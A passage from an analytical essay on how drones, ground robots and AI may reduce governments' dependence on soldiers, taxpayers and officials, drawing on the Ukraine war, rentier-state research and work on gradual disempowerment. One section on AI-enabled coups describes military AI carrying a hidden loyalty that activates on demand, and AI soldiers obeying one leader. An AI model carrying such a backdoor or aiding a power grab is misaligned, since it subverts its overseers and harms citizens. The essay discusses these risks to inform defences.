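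Ground robots have since become routine, mostly as delivery vehicles. Ukraine's completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion. Units earn points for each successful mission and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to record every mission, but that incentive is probably too weak to explain a fourfold rise.

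The vast majority of these missions carry supplies. Ground robots replace drivers on them because small flying drones have made the area near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring in food and ammunition, rotate troops or evacuate the wounded as they once did.

Assaults remain much harder for ground robots than deliveries. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) reports that Russian drones stopped the attack. He thinks the failure won't matter much, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. He may be right, but the Lyptsi attack had worked almost two years earlier, and Russia had also since learned how to fight robots. When Ukraine retook at least 277 square kilometres around the city of Lyman last summer, an army corps led the operation.

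Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. If the claim about supply runs is right, though, the robots had been doing work that soldiers would otherwise have done.

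### When a drone replaces a soldier

In economists' terms, drones substitute for soldiers when they do a job soldiers would otherwise do, such as carrying ammunition to a trench, and complement them when they make other people's work more useful or necessary. A drone can kill everyone in a trench, but soldiers still have to occupy it. The more trenches drones clear, the more infantry an army can use, along with people to operate and repair the drones and bring up batteries.

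A hypothetical brigade shows how the two effects can offset each other. It holds a stretch of front for a year, first with no drones on either side, then with drones only on its own side, then with drones on both. "Lost" means killed or too badly hurt to return.

| | No drones | Drones on its own side only | Drones on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 800 | 350 | 350 |
| Drone crews | 0 | 150 | 150 |
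| Repair, supply and other work | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Soldiers lost each month | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Soldiers needed over the year | 1,240 | 820 | 1,180 |

The last row adds the brigade's posts (1,000 without drones, 700 with them) to its losses over twelve months. When only one side has drones, the brigade needs a third fewer people. When both sides have them, it still has 30 percent fewer soldiers at the front at any time, but the government must find only 5 percent fewer people over the year. If the brigade's drones then let it capture two villages that each need 60 infantry to hold, the year's total rises to 1,300 people, more than it needed without drones.

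The numbers are made up, and better protection for the crews would change the answer. But the example shows why a government with a small garrison may still have to recruit many people. The American campaigns against militants resemble the middle column, and the war in Ukraine looks more like the last one. The table also leaves out factory workers, and a government needs more of them as it orders more drones. Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025.

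### How the two governments found men

If drones had made soldiers unimportant, neither government would have taken political risks to get more of them. Both did, in different ways.

Ukraine has relied mainly on compulsion. All men between 18 and 60 must register, the army can mobilise those from 25 to 60, and desertion carries five to 12 years in prison, according to Štandard's *Two million Ukrainians are avoiding mobilization*. Most men of military age may not leave the country. Yet the government has been wary of mobilising the youngest men. Parliament voted in 2023 to lower the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25, and President Volodymyr Zelensky waited almost a year to sign the law. American officials later urged him to lower the age to 18, but he refused. In 2025 his government offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 about $24,000 for a year's service, and that summer it let men aged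 18 to 22 travel abroad again.

Ukraine's attempts to compel men to serve have worked badly. When Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, he told parliament that 2 million Ukrainians were wanted for evading mobilisation and 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave (The Kyiv Independent, *2 million Ukrainians evading mobilization, another 200,000 soldiers AWOL*, 2026). The 2 million is more than twice the size of the army, though it probably includes men who only failed to update their papers. Prosecutors had opened nearly 290,000 criminal cases against soldiers for leaving their units, according to the Kyiv Post. The ministry Fedorov inherited was also about $7 billion short, so it could not easily solve the problem by spending more.

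Ukraine has not held the presidential election due in 2024 because martial law forbids it, but the government still has to keep its soldiers willing to serve. In July 2026 Zelensky dismissed an unpopular commander-in-chief and appointed Mykhailo Drapatyi, a popular general whom many expected to reform the army, according to Terajima's *100 days in, what changed for Ukraine's soldiers under Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi?* (2026). When a new commander took over the 53rd Mechanised Brigade that spring, as many as 380 soldiers were leaving without permission each month. New leadership improved recruitment and retention, according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns*. The commander has an interest in reporting his own success, but his account fits Levi's idea that people serve more willingly under authorities they trust.

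In September 2022 Russia called up 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. For years afterwards it did not announce another such wave, and instead paid men to sign up. In July 2024 President Vladimir Putin doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, about $4,600, and regional governments added their own. Moscow's city government paid 1.9 million roubles, about $22,000, several times what many men in poorer regions earned in a year. The federal government also dropped the upper age limit for contract soldiers, recruited in prisons, and brought in about 11,000 North Korean troops. Russian officials say that more than 400,000 people signed contracts in each of 2024 and 2025.

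That is about 35,000 recruits a month, slightly more than the roughly 30,000 soldiers a month Ukraine says its drones killed or wounded in 2026. If the Ukrainian figures are close to right, Russia had to keep recruiting at almost that pace to stop its army from shrinking. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, attributed a jump in Russian losses in October to hidden mobilisation inside Russia, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

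The Russian state needs the agreement of the men who enlist for money, but not that of a Moscow office worker whose son stays at home. Paying for soldiers let Putin continue a war with more than a million casualties while asking little of the people best placed to make trouble for him. American draft boards may have shielded some voters in a similar way. So Russia still needs a very large number of its people, some for their money and labour and others to risk their lives fighting.

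### Does power move from citizens to firms?

John Severini, a doctoral student at Georgetown University, argues that robots will change whom states depend on. In his view, a sovereign's power rests on its ability to direct its citizens' capacity for violence, which citizens can take back by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. He notes that all of these have happened in the war in Ukraine. Robots don't desert, but a state that fights with them depends on the firms that design, repair and update them, so he expects political influence to pass to those firms.

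Severini thinks the state cannot easily get that influence back. Once an army plans its operations with a firm's software, it needs the firm's engineers to change the software and slowly loses the knowledge to check it without help. Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to analyse images and help plan strikes, began as a $70 million contract and grew to $1.5 billion, of which nearly $800 million went to the data company Palantir. He thinks seizing a firm would not help much, because its value lies in its staff, who could leave for a competitor.

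His best-known example is the satellite links that Ukraine uses to steer some of its drones. They run on Starlink, the internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and on Starshield, its military version. Early in the war Musk refused Ukraine access to Starlink in the waters off Crimea. In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian drones using Starshield began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which left interceptor drones too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry later announced that full speed was back, but within days it reported a new speed limit, and an official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day (Katola 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). SpaceX denied that anything had changed.

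Zelensky complained that there was "too much power in the hands of one very wealthy person" (quoted in Fenbert 2026, *Musk reposts tweet calling Starlink service for Ukraine 'mistake'*). But it is unclear whether Musk or the US government held that power. Musk says the government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield, and the government has not explained the cap. Senior Ukrainian officials believe Washington was pressuring them during peace talks. If they are right, one state used a firm to control another, much as a seller of armed drones can withhold spare parts. Musk's earlier decision about Crimea is better evidence for Severini, because the firm's owner made that decision himself.

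Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that, according to the general who led the Lyman operation, the cap also affected his troops only briefly and hurt civilians more. Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, so losing interceptors left power stations and homes exposed. A soldier near Kupiansk told Cook that the restrictions had brought "a deep feeling of injustice and disappointment". When a government loses a supplier, its soldiers may still have to make up for the loss.

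The United States is a stronger test, because the state and the firm are in the same country. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed with the Pentagon over the use of its AI in autonomous weapons. The government imposed a sanction on the company, and by June 2026 the dispute had become a legal one. Severini sees this as a sign of how indispensable private firms have become, since the armed forces kept using Claude in their strikes on Iran during the dispute. But that can also support the opposite conclusion, that the government can punish a firm for objecting and still use its software.

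Other American cases are just as mixed. During the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. SpaceX had real bargaining power, but used it to get a better price, which a state can usually afford. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and the program continued with Palantir. Severini accepts that firms do not yet coordinate their objections. Without coordination, a single firm that refuses can lose its contract to a rival, whereas mass desertion can end a war even if nobody organises it.

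The Google case also suggests that some of this dependence may pass through firms back to people. A company that needs scarce engineers must care whether they approve of the work, so a few thousand employees may have some of the influence that millions of conscripts once had. But they would be a very small, unusual and unelected group of citizens.

Severini's prediction only partly fits the war in Ukraine. He expects countries short of people to turn to robots first, and thinks Russia, which can mobilise more men, may do without advanced ones. Ukraine, with less than a third of Russia's population, has moved quickly, but Russia has also fielded thousands of simple robots. He calls desertion and mutiny "solved problems when robots predominate", but robots do not predominate in either army. Ukraine's army is probably the most heavily robotic ever to fight a major war, yet it has a desertion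 crisis. The country has come to depend on foreign firms and still needs its own citizens almost as much as before.

### How far automation has gone

A person still steers most drones. Interceptors that could find their own targets would not have failed when the Starshield cap made them lose their links to their operators. Jamming has pushed both armies to steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which limit their range. Jamming also gives them a reason to remove the operator altogether. Severini writes that both sides have already used fully autonomous drones, which have killed soldiers but are only beginning to affect strategy.

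Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting them, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a slower path towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

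The Pentagon is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in September. A four-star officer will lead it. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, describes the command's job as advancing robotic and autonomous equipment across all the services. A 30 November memo that Vincent obtained sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating.

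Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law. The memo also sets 4 December as the deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics, so trained people are among the first things the Autonomous Warfare Command needs.

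## How might AI reduce a state's dependence on its citizens?

Robots do some of the work of Ukraine's soldiers, but the country still needs an army and people to earn the money that pays for the robots. Some researchers think AI could end a state's need for taxpayers and officials as well as soldiers. A government that needed very little from its people might make less effort to serve them.

### What the state gets from its people

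In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors argue that citizens influence a state in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote. The other comes from the state's reliance on them, and it works even when nobody intends it. The paper extends Tilly's argument about war to the economy, where a government that wants productive workers builds schools. Its authors think the need for educated citizens also helped South Korea and Taiwan democratize. In their view, this second kind of influence may be the larger one, but it is hard to notice because every state so far has had it.

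Most governments get most of their revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, so they gain when people are healthy, skilled and employed. If AI systems did most of the work and earned most of the income, the state would gain more from supporting the AI industry than from supporting its citizens.

Governments have to avoid provoking the communities that their soldiers and police come from, and individual soldiers may refuse an order, as they did in Bangladesh in 2024. AI could let a small staff watch a whole population and stop a protest before a crowd forms. People now write the laws, judges interpret them, and clerks can use some common sense in applying them. AI systems could also come to do much of this work, and the rules might grow so complicated that a citizen would need another AI to use them.

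AI could reduce a state's dependence on its citizens without anyone planning it. A state that automates its army and economy gains an advantage over rivals that don't. Software costs less than officials, and leaders may like that it has no convictions or power base of its own. Many of the changes would also help people, and a minister who automates a benefits office probably just wants to shorten the queue.

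Elections could continue, but the politicians who won them would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Voters would struggle to judge the results. Strikes and protests would matter less to a state that could carry on without the people taking part, and it would face fewer consequences for cutting back people's rights. Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but have less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic freedoms or even a living.

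The weakest step in the argument is the inference that states will treat citizens worse because they have less incentive to treat them well. Governments have given people rights without needing them as soldiers, as India did. The argument can still hold if dependence is only one of several reasons that states serve people, but it must be a large one, and nobody has measured how large it is.

AI can already do a good deal of skilled desk work. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that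 staff gave them in October. Use in the wider economy lags behind. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

### A country that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical country shows how the incentive could change. Its economy produces 1,000 a year, of which 600 goes to workers as wages and 400 to owners as profits. The government takes 40 percent of wages, counting income tax, social contributions and sales tax on workers' purchases, and 10 percent of profits. Then AI doubles the economy but replaces most workers, so wages fall to 200 and profits rise to 1,800.

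| | Before AI | After AI, same tax rates | After AI, profits taxed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Tax from profits | 40 | 180 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 280 | 260 | 620 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 86% | 31% | 13% |

Suppose a school programme costs 10 a year and raises wages by 5 percent. Before AI, that adds 30 to wages and 12 to tax revenue, so the programme pays for itself. After AI, it adds 10 to wages and 4 to revenue. A government that collects 620 can easily afford the programme, but it now loses 6 a year on it.

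Workers also lose bargaining power. Before AI, a month-long general strike stops production and costs the government about a twelfth of its yearly revenue. After AI, if the machines keep running, the same strike costs it a twelfth of 80, or about 1 percent of revenue in the last column.

None of this forces the government to close the school. Voters can still elect a party that will pay for it, and a country with 620 to spend can treat its people better than one with 280. But the owners of firms now pay 87 percent of the revenue, and they can threaten to move abroad, so ministers have a strong reason to listen to them.

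If AI shifts income from workers to owners, a government that relies on taxing work could become poorer even if the economy doubles. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the economy. It is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to owners and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent of the economy when owners receive 40 percent of income, and less than 10 percent when they receive 90 percent. The government could tax profits instead, but AI companies can record their profits in countries with low taxes.

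Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a token tax, a tax on the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies bill for. Each government would add a percentage to the bills for AI used in its country, so a country without an AI industry could still collect money. The tax would help with the shortage in the middle column but do much less about the incentive, because the state would still depend on revenue from AI use rather than from people's work. Irwin and colleagues want such laws in place before governments lose their reasons to pass them.

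### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about companies as well as states. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that can do people's jobs would remove the incentive to invest in people, and they call the result the intelligence curse. They take the idea from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve ordinary people less well than their peers do.

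Teachers could lose their jobs even if most parents still want a human to teach their children, because somebody has to pay for the school. A government that no longer profits from educated workers may be unwilling to pay, and parents without wages may be unable to. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

Drago and Laine expect the curse from AI to be worse than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has reason to train his people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. A ruler with oil can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers and civil servants. AI could replace many of them too.

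Drago and Laine expect a few people to control the AI, at least for a while, and to keep most of the gains. Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the rich and politicians may lose power too, as AI systems make more of the decisions.

The intelligence curse treats governments rather like investors, but governments don't always behave that way. They pay for the care of people who will never work and give pensions to people who have stopped working. Drago and Laine can reply that these people vote, which is their second reason for governments to support citizens. Much therefore depends on whether votes would still give governments that reason once they no longer need people's work.

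*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money to tell whether the curse has arrived. It reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia 75 percent, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. The test is easy to apply but a poor guide on its own, because Norway and Congo have similar figures but treat their people very differently.

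### A coup that needs few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might instead take power quickly and deliberately. Anyone who seizes a state today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do enough of their work for a few people to manage without the rest.

AI might reduce a state's dependence on its citizens in at least three ways. A head of state could have AI soldiers and officials built to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could hide a loyalty in a system that the armed forces later adopt, and the system would work normally until that loyalty was called on. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design that would otherwise take thousands of experts.

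| | Slow loss of influence | Sudden seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends it | Possibly nobody | A small group |
| What AI has to replace | Most paid work and much of government | Enough soldiers, officials and experts to take and hold power |
| What happens to elections | They continue but matter less | The group cancels, rigs or ignores them |
| What might prevent it | Giving people influence that doesn't depend on their work | Stopping any small group from controlling powerful AI alone |

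The two dangers can also combine. If a coup came while most people still had jobs, the new rulers would depend on them for taxes and labour, much as other dictators do. After decades of automation, fewer people would be able to resist a coup, and the rulers would need less from the population afterwards.

Some remedies for citizens' slow loss of influence could increase the danger from a coup. Heavy taxes on AI profits would let the government support people without wages, but they would also give more money to anyone who captured the government. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and armed forces that buy AI from several suppliers. These measures would do little to stop citizens from slowly losing influence, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed the law.

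Rosa Brooks argued in 2013 that drones raise few new issues, but she does think new technology changes who can threaten a democracy. In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025), she argues that scholars pay too much attention to the armed forces, because cyberattacks, AI, disinformation and financial manipulation now give companies and individuals means of mass coercion too. Her account also shows that getting loyalty from people takes effort. In the first two months of his second term, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other senior officers, and replaced them with people he considered more loyal. He had to do this publicly and one officer at a time, and the replacements could still refuse an order. A leader whose forces ran on software might only have to change the software's instructions.

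### What oil did to governments

The main historical support for the slow version comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, summarise how researchers think oil keeps autocrats in power. The ruler uses oil revenue to keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say in government. He also pays the armed forces well, and they silence the people who still do.

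Many studies had found that autocracies with oil were less likely to become democracies, but these countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to account for this by following each country over time, using data back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil harmed democracy. They also judged that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

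Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and the same kind of model, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of a curse before then either. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. With the threshold at $500, the difference was fivefold. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had studied the 53 countries without comparing them to countries that had few resources. Most of the 53 had become more democratic, but the countries with few resources had democratized more.

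They argue that the change happened because foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Lall reached the same conclusion about the timing after filling gaps in the data with statistical estimates.

The 2022 study covers 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. Democracy could have been spreading anyway, so Andersen and colleagues also compared each country's change with the general trend among the 36. After 15 years, the countries past their peak had gained about nine points on a 100-point scale that measures fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association. Countries that peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points.

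The details also fit the theory. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP within ten years, and protests for democracy became more common. For most of that time the governments did not become more violent. Something else could have caused these changes, but it is hard to see what would have coincided with the peak in so many countries at different dates. Even so, the countries past their peak were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

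Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say there is no consensus that a political resource curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth helps existing autocracies last. Other critics suspect that the pattern comes from the particular history of the Middle East and North Africa.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, so the comparison with AI depends on who gets the money. A country whose AI came from companies in California would lose its wage taxes without gaining a new source of revenue to replace them. Its government might need its citizens as much as ever but find that they had little left to tax. The closest parallel to an oil state would be a country that had successful AI companies and taxed them heavily.

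### Norway, Guyana and Oman

Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil income must make a government independent of its people. The public fund that invests its oil money holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country is among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine doubt that others can copy it. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press when it found oil.

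Many rich democracies that will adopt AI early already have most of these things. Masi and Ricciuti found that the effect of oil discoveries on democracy differs between countries, and according to Drago and Laine, the countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This is encouraging, but Norway still gets about 70 percent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, hospitals and armed forces. Norway is evidence that a good democracy can live partly on oil, but its experience doesn't show whether citizens keep their influence when the state hardly needs them.

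Guyana was a much less settled democracy when it found oil. ExxonMobil announced the discovery in May 2015, and oil now supplies more than 37 percent of government revenue. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, chose the country because the theory predicts trouble there. After the election of March 2020, somebody did alter the vote tallies in favour of President David Granger, who conceded only after five months of domestic and foreign pressure. But Swenson and Schmoll attribute the crisis to winner-take-all elections in a country that votes largely along ethnic lines. Governments there had rigged or disputed elections long before the oil discovery.

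The study rests partly on 11 interviews and covers only the first years of Guyana's oil boom, so oil could still change the country's politics. But it is a useful warning that if a democracy decays while AI spreads, AI will be easy to blame, whether or not it caused the decay.

The effects of oil wealth vary even among dictatorships. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money. Irwin and colleagues name Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which seems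 inconsistent with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog think fear of revolt explains much of the difference, because it pushed some rulers to buy off the whole population. That fear made Omanis healthier, but they still could not vote the sultan out. People can therefore do well for a time under a government they don't control, but they are safe only as long as the ruler thinks he needs to keep them quiet. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make rulers much less afraid of revolt.

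### Could citizens keep their influence anyway?

Retired people are perhaps the best evidence that votes can influence a government that doesn't otherwise depend on the voters. They seldom serve in the army and can't go on strike, but governments protect their pensions, largely because they vote. An electorate that lived on AI profits might use its votes to protect its income in the same way. In the invented country, most people would clearly gain from the 30 percent tax on profits, so a party that promised it should win.

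But pensioners vote in a country where their children work and pay taxes, and where officials would refuse to ignore an election. No country has had an electorate made up almost entirely of people in a pensioner's position. Guyana's election result stood in the end because people and foreign governments insisted on it. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI companies to spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so voters might never demand the tax.

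Ownership might serve citizens better than a vote or a welfare payment. If a public fund owned a third of the invented country's capital, it would receive 600 a year in pre-tax profits after AI, as much as all the country's workers earned before AI. Norway's fund shows that a state can run one honestly, but such a fund would still depend on the government choosing not to spend the money on itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that when the state hands out income, it gains power over the people, who previously had power over the state.

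Shares that people held in their own names would be harder to take away, since a government would have to confiscate them from millions of owners. But shares still depend on courts and police for protection, and shareholders cannot put pressure on a government by withholding labour. Ownership would probably protect people best if they acquired it while they could still bargain for it with their work.

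AI could also help citizens watch and influence their governments. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe several encouraging tests. In one, an AI system read people's private opinions and wrote statements for the group to agree on. The members preferred these to statements written by humans. In another, AI suggested politer wording to Americans who were arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and respect for opponents increased. Summerfield and colleagues also expect AI to help people learn their rights and help policymakers use data better.

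Today's models are far stronger than the ones in those tests, so they could probably do all this better, and they could also persuade better. Messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 percent. A group that reaches an agreement still needs a government that will act on it, and none of these tests involved a government that had something to lose by listening.

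Finally, a state may still need its people to see it as legitimate, meaning that it has a right to rule them. If Levi is right, it also collects more from them that way than by force. Kulveit and his co-authors agree that even simple tasks such as collecting taxes now rely on cooperation. But that cooperation is worth less to the state as the alternatives get cheaper. A state that takes most of its money from a few AI companies loses little when people evade their taxes, and one with good surveillance needs fewer citizens to obey willingly.

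A government would still need some people, such as the engineers who maintain its AI systems and the officers who command them. They would have great influence over it, as the generals in Dhaka had over Hasina. They might use that influence on everyone's behalf, but they would be few enough for the government to buy off.

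## How far does the drone evidence apply to AI?

No state has yet replaced most of its soldiers, officials and taxpayers with AI, so nobody can observe how such a state would treat its people. Armed drones offer a partial test. Over 25 years they have removed governments' need for some citizens to be willing to risk death in an attack.

| | What drones changed | What AI might change | What the evidence supports |
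|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | A government can attack a weak enemy with almost no risk to its own side | Machines could do most of the fighting even in a large war | Leaders order small, safe operations more readily. Public support rises a little or not at all. Russia and Ukraine still need huge numbers of soldiers |
| Obedience | Fewer people have to agree to fire | Software could watch crowds and fire on them without anyone's agreement | Soldiers' refusal has helped to bring rulers down. There is no well-documented case of drones saving a ruler after the army refused |
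| Money | Almost nothing | Revenue from a few AI companies could replace taxes on wages | Drones offer no evidence. Oil income probably helps autocrats last |
| Work | Little, since large drones need many support staff | AI could do much of the work of officials, engineers and factory staff | Drones offer almost no evidence |
| Formal checks | American lawyers used the attackers' safety to avoid the 60-day limit | Elections could continue while voters and legislators rely on AI they cannot check | Presidents also avoided the limit in a war that killed Americans, so drones explain only part of this |

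Most findings from drone research fall in the rows for lives and formal checks, but the AI argument depends at least as much on the other three.

### Why the drone record may understate the danger

A president who orders drone strikes still needs taxpayers to pay for them, crews to carry them out and voters to re-elect his party. If drones changed his behaviour only a little, it may be because these needs were enough to restrain him.

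Suppose citizens have four ways to stop a government from harming them: refusing to risk their lives, to obey orders, to pay taxes or to work. Each succeeds half the time, independently of the others, and one success is enough. With all four, citizens stop the government 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). As they lose the four ways one by one, that falls to 88 percent, 75 percent, 50 percent and finally zero. The drop grows from 6 percentage points for the first loss to 50 for the last. Someone who had seen only the first loss would probably conclude that a government's dependence on its citizens hardly matters.

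In practice, the four ways of resisting depend on one another. For example, a general strike is more dangerous to a government whose soldiers won't break it. If citizens needed all four, losing any one would end their influence, and drones should have had a dramatic effect. They didn't, which counts against the idea that citizens need all four. But drones removed only part of the first way, because the end of the draft and safer bombing had already removed much of it.

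Effects could also take decades to appear. A government that stops needing its people still has courts, elections and habits from the time when it did. Western European democracies have so far survived the end of mass conscription, but many people who grew up under it still vote or hold office. Governments of oil states took control of the profits in the 1970s, and researchers needed several decades of later data to identify the political effect.

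*Gradual Disempowerment* points to a deeper problem with any historical comparison, because even governments that confiscated property, revoked rights or committed genocide still relied on people. In the paper's view, this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Workers' share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, so the past can't show how politics would change if that share collapsed.

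### Why it may overstate the danger

American drone strikes mostly harmed people who could not vote in American elections. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found majorities against the strikes in 39 countries and majorities in favor only in Israel, Kenya and the United States, according to TIME's *Americans Support Drone Strikes, Rest of World Begs to Differ*. This foreign disapproval had little effect on a president's chances of re-election.

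AI that replaced workers would harm the government's own voters. Workers who lost their jobs would know it firsthand, whereas most Americans would not have known about a strike in Pakistan unless they followed the news. In survey experiments, citizens supported wars less when the wars required a draft or higher taxes. Many would presumably object to losing their income too, and at first they would still have all their usual ways of resisting.

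People may also care more about victims they know something about. Paul Lushenko, a scholar of drone warfare, and his co-authors varied what Americans read about the targets of drone strikes, such as their skin colour, location and sex. Lushenko (2025) reports in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that support was highest among people who read none of these details. He takes this to mean that knowing more about a target can change people's views. A government that used force at home would be attacking people whose neighbours and colleagues already knew them.

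These are good reasons to expect resistance, but it has to come in time. People have the most power to resist early in automation, when only a few have lost anything. A government could also let the losses fall on people whose votes it doesn't need, much as American draft boards seem to have sent more men to die from counties with uncompetitive elections. And if AI made most people richer while they lost influence, they might see no reason to resist at all.

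The drone record may also overstate the danger because drones help find targets as well as protect their crews. Some of the extra strikes probably hit people whom a government would have attacked anyway if it had known where they were. Attributing all the extra strikes to weaker domestic constraint would exaggerate how much governments change when they need less from their citizens.

### One country and weak enemies

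Most of the cases come from the United States. *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) found that reassurance about soldiers' safety hardly changed the views of the Europeans surveyed, so findings about American voters may not hold elsewhere. Findings about American presidents may also reflect an unusually powerful presidency or a volunteer army with bases around the world.

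A slow effect is also very hard to detect in one country. If a democracy has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious decline, and needing fewer soldiers doubles it to 2 percent, the chance of a decline over 25 years rises from 22 percent to 40 percent. That is a large increase in risk, but the country would still have a 60 percent chance of avoiding a serious decline. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 100 democracies that had made the change and 100 that had not, and fewer than 200 democracies exist.

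The United States has mostly used drones against weak enemies. Walsh and Schulzke argue that drones reduce the burden of war most when the enemy can neither shoot them down nor easily hurt the country using them in other ways, and they write that many of the American conflicts with militant groups in which drones were used fit this description. The war in Ukraine, where both armies have drones, looks very different. The American record is therefore a poor guide to how AI would affect a war between major powers, which might still need as many people as possible.

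The drone evidence may be a better guide to what a government could do to its own people. An unarmed crowd cannot shoot down a drone or strike back at its operator, so in this respect it resembles the militants more than the Russian army. But unlike the militants, the crowd's members pay taxes to the government, run its trains and have relatives in its police.

States that use AI may also need more officials than the argument assumes. Lindsay (2023), a scholar of military technology, argues that military AI works only within strong institutions, so armed forces that adopt it are likely to become more bureaucratic. If he is right, the state would still need people to write the rules, check the data and handle exceptions. But he also expects automation to prolong limited conflicts in which human suffering goes largely unnoticed, which is close to the drone critics' original complaint. Much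 of his case depends on AI being unable to replace human judgment, which may change.

### When software decides whom to kill

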